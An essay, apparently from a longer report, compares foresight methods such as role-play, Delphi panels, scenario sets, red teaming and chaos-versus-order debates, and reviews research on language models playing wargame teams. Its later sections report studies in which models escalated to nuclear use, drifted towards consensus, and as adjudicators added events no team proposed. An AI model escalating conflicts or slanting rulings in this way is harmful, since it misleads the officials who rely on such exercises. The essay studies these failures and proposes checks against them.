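| Share of forecasts that were correct | Six conflicts (2002) | Eight conflicts (2005) |
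|---|---|---|
| Students using their own judgement | 28 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Game theorists | 37 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Students acting out the conflict | 64 per cent | 62 per cent |

Choosing at random would have been right 28 per cent of the time in the eight conflicts, so the game theorists did barely better than guessing. More experienced game theorists did no better than the rest. Taking the most common result from several role-plays gave the right answer in seven of the eight conflicts. These results contradicted the expectations of 77 academics, students and practitioners, who had guessed that game theorists would get about 50 per cent right and role-players about 40.

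Earlier work by Scott Armstrong had suggested the same. Knowledge at Wharton's *role playing as a forecasting tool* gives figures of 56 per cent for role-play and 16 per cent for expert opinion.

Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, objected to Green's choice of conflicts, suggesting that game theory might suit some kinds better than others. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that their concerns didn't threaten the conclusion, then chose the three new conflicts to match types that game theorists had already tried to predict. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39 per cent on these conflicts, but the role-players reached 63 per cent.

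Green's evidence has other weaknesses. Green found no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so the experiments tested the experts' judgement more than the theory. Eight conflicts is a small sample, and in 2005 Green could find no comparisons of this kind except Armstrong's and the new studies. Green also compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts were over, but people facing a new kind of AI crisis won't have a short list that is sure to include the right answer.

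Role-play also takes more people. In the 2002 study, 933 participants produced 158 role-play forecasts, about six people for each, while 290 participants produced 207 forecasts by judgement alone. Organisations must also be willing to believe the result. Executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand power company, role-played their competitors in a new electricity market. The executives ignored the competitors' behaviour in the game because it was so unlike what they expected. A manager later told Green that the exercise had foretold the future, as the company found out to its detriment.

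Imagining the other side's position doesn't seem to be a good way to predict its decisions. In *Role Thinking*, Green asked naval postgraduates to think through how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, and their forecasts were little better than chance. This is a problem for the debate, because a chaos team that predicts what a finance minister will do is in much the same position as those postgraduates. If an argument depends on such a prediction, organisers should have several small groups act out the decision. They shouldn't expect 62 per cent accuracy, though, because Green's conflicts involved a few parties and a fairly clear choice, while AI games such as Intelligence Rising cover many years and settle important events with dice.

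### The methods compared

The costs in this table are rough, since a small exercise of any kind is cheaper than a large one.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Can anyone score it? | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos and order debate | One scenario, one proposition, two assigned teams | Tested assumptions, cruxes, warning signs | The forecasts, but not the arguments | Half a day for about twelve people | Mistaking the better argument for the likelier outcome |
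| Forecasting tournament | Precise questions and many forecasters | Probabilities | Yes, once the answers arrive | Low per question, plus the wait | Underestimating rapid change |
| Delphi panel | Experts' anonymous ratings and reasons | Group estimates and a map of disagreement | Only if the questions are precise | About three months for the 2026 panel | Sharing the worries of the people who volunteer |
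| Scenario set | Uncertain factors and expert advice | Several different futures | Hardly ever | About eight months for CFG | Treating the chosen futures as the only ones |
| Threatcasting | Specialist briefings and an imagined victim | Threat stories, gates and flags | The flags, if they have dates | A workshop and the analysis afterwards | Assuming that defenders do nothing |
| Red teaming | A real plan or system | Weaknesses and possible repairs | Partly, by testing the weaknesses | From an afternoon to many weeks | Finding flaws without knowing which matter |
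| Role-play | Roles, goals and a conflict | Decisions and surprises | Yes, if a real decision follows | Hours for each group, and several groups | Reading the game's rules as facts about the world |
| Risk model | Data, expert estimates and a chain of causes | Expected harm, with a range | Partly, against later losses | High, because it needs specialists and data | Multiplying small errors into large ones |

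The debate differs from the other methods listed mainly because someone is assigned to contradict each step. Its row describes what the format should produce, judging from similar methods.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

The main danger of a vivid scenario is that each detail makes it easier to believe and less likely to happen.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, at 0.47 per cent compared with 0.14 per cent. But the combination can't be more likely than a suspension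 alone, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. The invasion made the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the break.

A chaos team can do the same thing without meaning to. Suppose its story has five steps: criminals get into the payment network, the backups fail, banks and regulators disagree about restarting, the repairs run late, and shops stop accepting cards. Each step has an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. Most listeners would nod at every step, but the chance of the whole story is

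0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

The story will probably not happen, even though each part of it probably would if the story got that far.

The chaos team has two good replies. The first is that the steps may reinforce each other. If the break-in is 80 per cent likely and makes each of the other four steps 95 per cent likely, the chance of the whole sequence rises to 65 per cent. The second is that other routes may lead to the same outcome. If two unrelated routes each have a 33 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 55 per cent. An adjudicator should therefore check both how the steps are connected and what else could lead to the same outcome.

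Considering many routes creates a different problem, because each one can come to seem more likely than it is. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had experts explore scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, then give probabilities for outcomes that couldn't happen together. The probabilities should have added up to one but came to more, because exploring each future had made it easier to imagine. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this than experts who held firmly to one big idea.

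Facilitators can find contradictions in people's estimates by asking, after the debate, how likely a long outage is overall and how likely it is from each main cause, with each outage assigned to a single cause. In a debate about card payments, for example, someone might put the chance that they are still down after ninety days at 20 per cent, but then give 15 per cent for technical damage, 15 for a dispute over the restart, 10 for a second attack and 10 for a loss of public confidence. The causes add up to 50 per cent, so the person has to raise the total or lower the parts.

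### Is it enough to say that scenarios test plans?

People who write scenarios often say that they aren't trying to predict anything. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes this case well in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. It argues that many AI policies sound good until someone has to write down what happens next. In its next scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. It then realised that neither country would have the technology to check that the other was complying, so it added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story. The missing technology was a real flaw in the plan, however unlikely the rest of the scenario was.

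The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a scenario written as a story doesn't show which parts its writers are confident about, and that writing it can make them surer of their views while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. It thinks the biggest danger may be becoming too attached to one scenario, so it recommends policies that would work in many.

It also suggests asking whether everyone in the scenario has already done what best serves their interests. One reader objected that governments often act from ego or whim. Green's experiments partly support this objection, since students who acted out a conflict predicted its outcome better than experts in rational strategy did.

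The defence holds as long as the group only wants to find flaws, but deciding which flaw to spend money on also takes probabilities. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that people need scenarios to catch important dangers that estimates alone would miss, and estimates to weigh costs against benefits.

### Choosing and combining methods

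An organisation that doesn't know what could go wrong should start with a scenario set or threatcasting. If it already has a plan, a red team is the quickest way to find the plan's weaknesses. A debate is more useful when people disagree about whether trouble would spread or die down, and role-play is more useful when the answer depends on how a few people would respond to one another. A forecasting tournament is one of the best ways to estimate the chance of a specific event within a year or two. A Delphi panel is better when the question needs specialist knowledge and won't have a clear answer soon, and a risk model is better when the organisation has to compare the cost of several protections.

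In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and advised AI companies to use several together. They suggested using scenario analysis to find risks and a Delphi panel to estimate how likely those risks are.

The people who write a scenario should probably not estimate its probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeated rounds in which one group writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and independent insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. The proposal follows an American programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb on a named street corner in Atlanta. The paper supports the idea with a mathematical model, not a trial. But separating the two jobs fits the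 evidence that advocates come to believe their own case and that people overestimate the likelihood of futures they have spent time imagining.

Suppose a finance ministry is deciding whether to build an emergency payment network for $30 million, which would prevent $1 billion of losses in a long outage. It could combine the methods like this:

1. Officials take two very different AI futures from a published set and write an attack on card payments into each.
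2. A chaos team and an order team debate each scenario and list the steps they disagree about.
3. Several small groups role-play any step that depends on what the banks and the regulator decide.
4. A Delphi panel of people who took no part in the debates estimates the chance of each step, while forecasters or bots take the questions that will have an answer within a year.
5. An analyst combines the estimates into a range for the chance of a long outage during the network's lifetime.

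The network is worth building if that chance is above 3 per cent, because 3 per cent of $1 billion is $30 million. If the whole range is on one side of 3 per cent, the ministry can decide. If it runs from 2 to 4 per cent, the analyst can find the step that causes most of the spread, and the two teams can debate it next.

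## Can AI systems play the two teams?

Language models can already do most of the jobs in a debate between a chaos team and an order team, including drafting the scenario, arguing either side, writing injects, taking notes and ruling on arguments. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system that automates games in which players can try any action they can describe. Models are good at listing far-reaching consequences that people overlook, but they are risky as adjudicators because they often escalate conflicts in simulations, and nobody is sure why.

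### Drafting the scenario

In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can anticipate the wider effects of four AI products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app for arranging assisted dying. They used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming exercise in which participants start with one development and repeatedly ask what would happen next.

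Six simulated participants, all run on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, went through three rounds, from immediate consequences to effects on society, without seeing one another's answers. The researchers ran the exercise 30 times for each product, then removed benefits and duplicates, which left 103 risks. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the same exercise on a screen, and some could ask an AI for suggestions. A panel of 170 experts rated the risks from the simulations, and another 120 experts rated 89 risks that people had identified.

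The risks the models generated were more often systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society. Experts thought of fewer and less systemic risks, but raters considered them more likely. Laypeople's risks had more emotional weight. Even with an AI's help, people produced a narrower set of risks than the models did. For some products, raters judged as few as 24 per cent of people's risks to be systemic.

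Different experts rated the two lists, so part of the gap may come from the raters. Nobody knows yet which risks will come true. For a debate about the next few years, a likely risk to one hospital may be more useful than an unlikely risk to all of society.

In a pilot for the study, the researchers gave the simulated participants no particular attitude, and more than 90 per cent of the final consequences were risks. They then made one participant alarmed, one sceptical, one overwhelmed, one curious, one cautiously optimistic and one enthusiastic. The pessimists wrote mostly risks, and the optimists contributed more benefits. So if organisers ask a model for a scenario in neutral terms, it may produce the chaos team's case, and the balance of any AI-written scenario depends heavily on the instructions.

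Few new risks or benefits appeared after about 20 runs, and environmental effects were almost entirely absent. Larger models write longer lists (GPT-5 produced about 122 consequences per run, against 81 from the smaller model), but environmental effects were just as scarce in GPT-5's lists. An organiser should check the list for missing subjects before generating more.

### Arguing the two sides

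A model will argue whichever side it is assigned, but two models may not keep disagreeing for long. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites earlier audits in which networks of models drifted towards consensus and showed consistent political leanings. An AI order team might therefore concede to a weak argument from the chaos team because of this drift towards consensus.

It is also unclear whether arguing assigned sides makes models' forecasts more accurate. In the closest 2026 experiment, *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, models deliberated without assigned sides. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave panels of identical models 250 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket whose answers were already known. Every model on a panel read the same half of the evidence, and the researchers divided the other half among them. The models then exchanged arguments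 and sources, but not probabilities, over several rounds.

This method's Brier score was 13 per cent better than the strongest alternative's, and 18 per cent better on a second set of 231 questions. Most of the benefit of deliberating disappeared when all the models read the same documents, because they tended to settle on the same mistake. On one question, a panel whose models all had the same evidence scored 0.46, while a panel with the evidence divided among its models scored 0.07.

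Li and colleagues explain this with a simple model of forecasting errors. Let *ρ* be the share of the evidence that everyone reads. If the shared and private documents are equally misleading on average, and the private ones mislead independently, the correlation between two forecasters' errors is

*ρ*² / (*ρ*² + (1 − *ρ*)²)

If all the evidence is shared, *ρ* and the correlation are both 1, and averaging the forecasts cancels none of the error. The correlation falls to 0.5 when half the evidence is shared. In practice, the panels did about equally well with 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the evidence shared, probably because models passed on their private documents by citing them.

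Identical evidence sheets suit human teams, but two copies of one model would probably do better if they shared half the evidence and the rest was split between them at random. Organisers shouldn't sort the unshared documents by side, because each team would then get only documents that support the case it already has to make.

The experiment also found that models tend to be overconfident that something unusual will happen. Li and colleagues correct for this by moving the panel's average towards 30 per cent, with a stronger correction for averages above 30, so an average of 70 per cent becomes 50. They chose the size of the correction using the same 250 questions, which makes the first result look slightly better than it should, but the correction also worked unchanged on the second set.

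The chaos team usually argues that something unusual will happen, so an AI forecast could favour that team merely because of how the organisers worded the proposition. The organisers can check by asking some models for the chance that card payments fail and others for the chance that they work. If the two answers add up to much more than 100 per cent, the wording is inflating the forecasts.

Organisers could test the effect of assigned sides directly and at little expense by giving the same questions and evidence to two sets of panels, assigning sides in only one set, and scoring everyone's final forecasts. They should also record each model's view before and after the exchange, as *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) does with opinion questions. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a model had revised its forecast or was still arguing its assigned side.

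### Where does the escalation come from?

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected their AI players to escalate because models in other studies had. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) and found sudden escalation with no reliable pattern. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models led opposing nuclear powers and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the simulations. Payne's models had eight de-escalatory options but used none of them in 21 games, according to King's College London's *Shall we play a game*.

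League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game between two invented nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. They ran three versions, a few times each:

| Version | What the AI players did |
|---|---|
| Each side sets its own goals | They avoided war, though there were demonstrations of nuclear weapons |
| The same, but Red has new tactical nuclear weapons | They avoided war, this time without demonstrations |
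| Red has orders to settle the dispute on its own terms | They used nuclear weapons |

Giving Red an objective started a war, but giving it more weapons didn't, so League and Dawson suspect that the escalation comes from the structure of the game. Payne attributes it to the models themselves. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data, which they think contains far more writing about deterrence and coercion than about calming a crisis.

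League and Dawson say they can't tell which explanation is right, because they had only a few runs and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players had no set goals at first, and they could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed version of a model, varying the goals and the menu separately. Those runs would show which change matters, but they might not settle the argument, since another model with the same orders as Red might have negotiated.

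Repeating a game doesn't reveal a model's bias. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak repeatedly while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. The readings agree closely, but they are all too high. Detecting the bias requires comparing the model with something else, such as other models, human players or historical cases. Historical cases can also mislead, though. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, apparently because the model was reciting the past instead of responding to the game. A model playing a finance minister might likewise replay 2008 in a very different crisis.

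A tendency to escalate would be especially harmful here because the chaos team needs a chain of events in which each problem makes the next one worse, and a model with this tendency would produce one easily. If the same model also judges the chain, its errors compound. Suppose five steps each have a 70 per cent chance, but the adjudicator puts each at 80 per cent. Each estimate would look reasonable on its own, but the estimated chance of the whole chain would be 33 per cent instead of 17.

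League and Dawson's third game closely resembles the debate's design, because organisers give the chaos team an objective too. Arguing for disorder is different from ordering a nuclear strike, so their result may not apply to the debate. If it does, an AI chaos team's dramatic story would mostly reflect its instructions.

The scenario's details can also bias the models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews research in which models' answers changed with the wording of a question, and an evaluation in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. In a debate about who carried out a cyberattack, organisers could swap the countries' names and check whether the models still identify the same country as the attacker.

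*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple user interventions substantially reduced escalation. But organisers might keep adjusting the instructions until the models behave as they expected, then treat the result as independent support. It is safer to settle the instructions using practice scenarios and keep them unchanged for the real one.

Panda and Reddie think that games played only by models reveal much more about models than about how people would fight a war. League and Dawson agree, but they still want to study such games because officials will probably use AI advice in real crises. A model's bias is therefore sometimes part of what the teams are debating. For example, if the bank regulator in the scenario relies on an AI adviser, the chaos team can reasonably ask what that adviser would recommend.

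### Five ways an AI debate could mislead

Glenn Matlin (2026) takes a stricter view in *Position*, arguing that open-ended games are dangerous because the models' language determines both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. Matlin names five ways these games can fail. The examples below apply these categories to an invented debate about card payments, and the checks are suggestions.

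| Failure | What it could look like in the debate | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A minister who already wants to restrict AI models announces that "the AI panel found that order would fail" | Record who commissioned the debate and what they wanted beforehand |
| Adjudication opacity | The AI adjudicator rules that banks can't restart in time, but nobody can tell which evidence decided it | Make each ruling cite its evidence, then run it again |
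| Role collapse | The order team's model starts agreeing with the chaos team, and both end with the same balanced summary | Have someone who can't see the team names guess which side each speech supports |
| Escalation-through-adjudication | The chaos team predicts queues at cash machines, and the adjudicator adds riots to the record | Forbid the adjudicator to introduce events |
| Failure of strategic imagination | Both teams replay an old banking crisis, and neither considers that supermarkets might let regular customers pay later | Have people write down unusual responses before they read the models' cases |

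The fourth failure is the easiest to miss, because readers of the record would expect the chaos team to exaggerate but would probably take the adjudicator's account as neutral. *Thumb on the scale* measured consistency in AI judges, but consistency does not prevent this failure, since a consistent judge can still add riots every time.

Matlin opposes using language-model games to inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence and open to outside checking, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Matlin says that neither ordinary benchmarks nor the games themselves can establish that a system is safe enough. The games can expose a model's failures, however, so Matlin thinks their proper use today is to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions.

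For a debate that would guide a ministry's spending, a safety case could reasonably contain the following:

- the exact version of each model, its instructions and the evidence it received
- every run, including those the organisers discarded
- what changed when they swapped the sides, reworded the proposition or used another company's model
- a comparison with human groups that debated the same scenario
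- the decisions that the result may inform, and the name of the person who answers for it

The comparison with human groups would be the most expensive item and probably the most valuable. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* cites a review in which 15 of 35 studies of simulated people relied only on subjective validation. A realistic-sounding speech by an AI playing a finance minister is weak evidence that a real minister would act that way.

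Matlin's standard may seem unfair, since human exercises rarely have to meet it. Team B had no safety case, and its estimates still influenced the argument over military spending. League and Dawson think AI players should be compared with human play, quirks included, rather than with perfection. Their argument is persuasive for a workshop that produces a list of questions to look up, because people will check the answers before acting on them. It is much less persuasive when the models' verdict goes straight to a minister, who can't question an AI adjudicator as they could a human panel.

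### Dividing the work

Practitioners mostly propose mixing people and models. Panda and Reddie suggest using AI to design scenarios, draft injects, help with adjudication and collect data, to give the people running a game more time to think. In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), the wargame practitioner James Moorhouse adds that models can play a decent opposing team and write a first draft of the report. Moorhouse writes from experience and offers no measurements, but most of the examples are specific enough for organisers to recognise.

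Moorhouse thinks that before the game a person has to find out what the client wants to know, which often differs from the question they first ask. A person also has to persuade busy officials to attend and decide what to leave out, because a model tends to include everything. In a debate between chaos and order, a person is most needed to choose the proposition. A model can offer twenty versions of it, but only someone who knows the client can tell which one would change a decision.

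Drafting injects is a good job for a model as long as a person chooses which ones to use. Organisers could ask for a dozen drafts, discard the one-sided ones, and have the model check the rest for contradictions with the scenario.

Even note-taking, which seems safer, needs care. According to Moorhouse, some of the most useful moments come when a player dismisses an opponent's move with "that would never happen", and they reach the final report only if a person makes sure of it. A model that summarises the morning might drop the remark because nobody discussed it. The adjudicators would want it included because an order team that dismisses a possibility without discussion may have no answer to it. A person should also notice who has gone quiet because their boss is sitting next to them, since a transcript would show the silence but not the cause.

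Moorhouse thinks AI often drafts decent rulings. But when a senior participant objects in front of everyone, someone with enough standing has to make the decision and defend it. Human adjudicators should finish their own grades before they read the model's draft, so that its fluent explanation doesn't sway them.

Organisers could also use AI for only one team. NSI Cyber and Tech Center's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) evaluated an AI adversary in a NATO crisis game set in the Arctic. The AI was built to represent a state's goals, institutions and limits on escalation. An AI chaos team would spare people from playing the pessimist in front of their colleagues. However, the human order team might take it less seriously, as people did with devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments. The human participants also couldn't swap sides.

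Both teams could also remain human, each with an AI assistant. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes games in which intelligence officers use selected AI assistants to support their own work and decisions. If possible, the two assistants should run on different companies' models, because otherwise both teams may receive much the same advice.

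Using AI in these ways saves less time than it appears to, because AI also creates work. Moorhouse points out that models produce far more text, which sounds right whether or not it is, so someone who knows the subject has to check it. If a model runs the debate a thousand times, a person must choose which runs a senior official should see. Senior staff learned to recognise good scenarios by spending years writing bad ones, and junior staff may miss that practice.

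A sensible first trial would run the AI debate overnight, 20 times with each of two companies' models, and keep the results sealed until the human teams had written their own cases in the morning. The teams would then read the list of AI arguments and take any they could defend under questioning. Afterwards, the organisers would count how many useful arguments had come only from the models and how many only from people. If the models had added no useful arguments of their own after a few debates, the group could stop paying someone to check their output.
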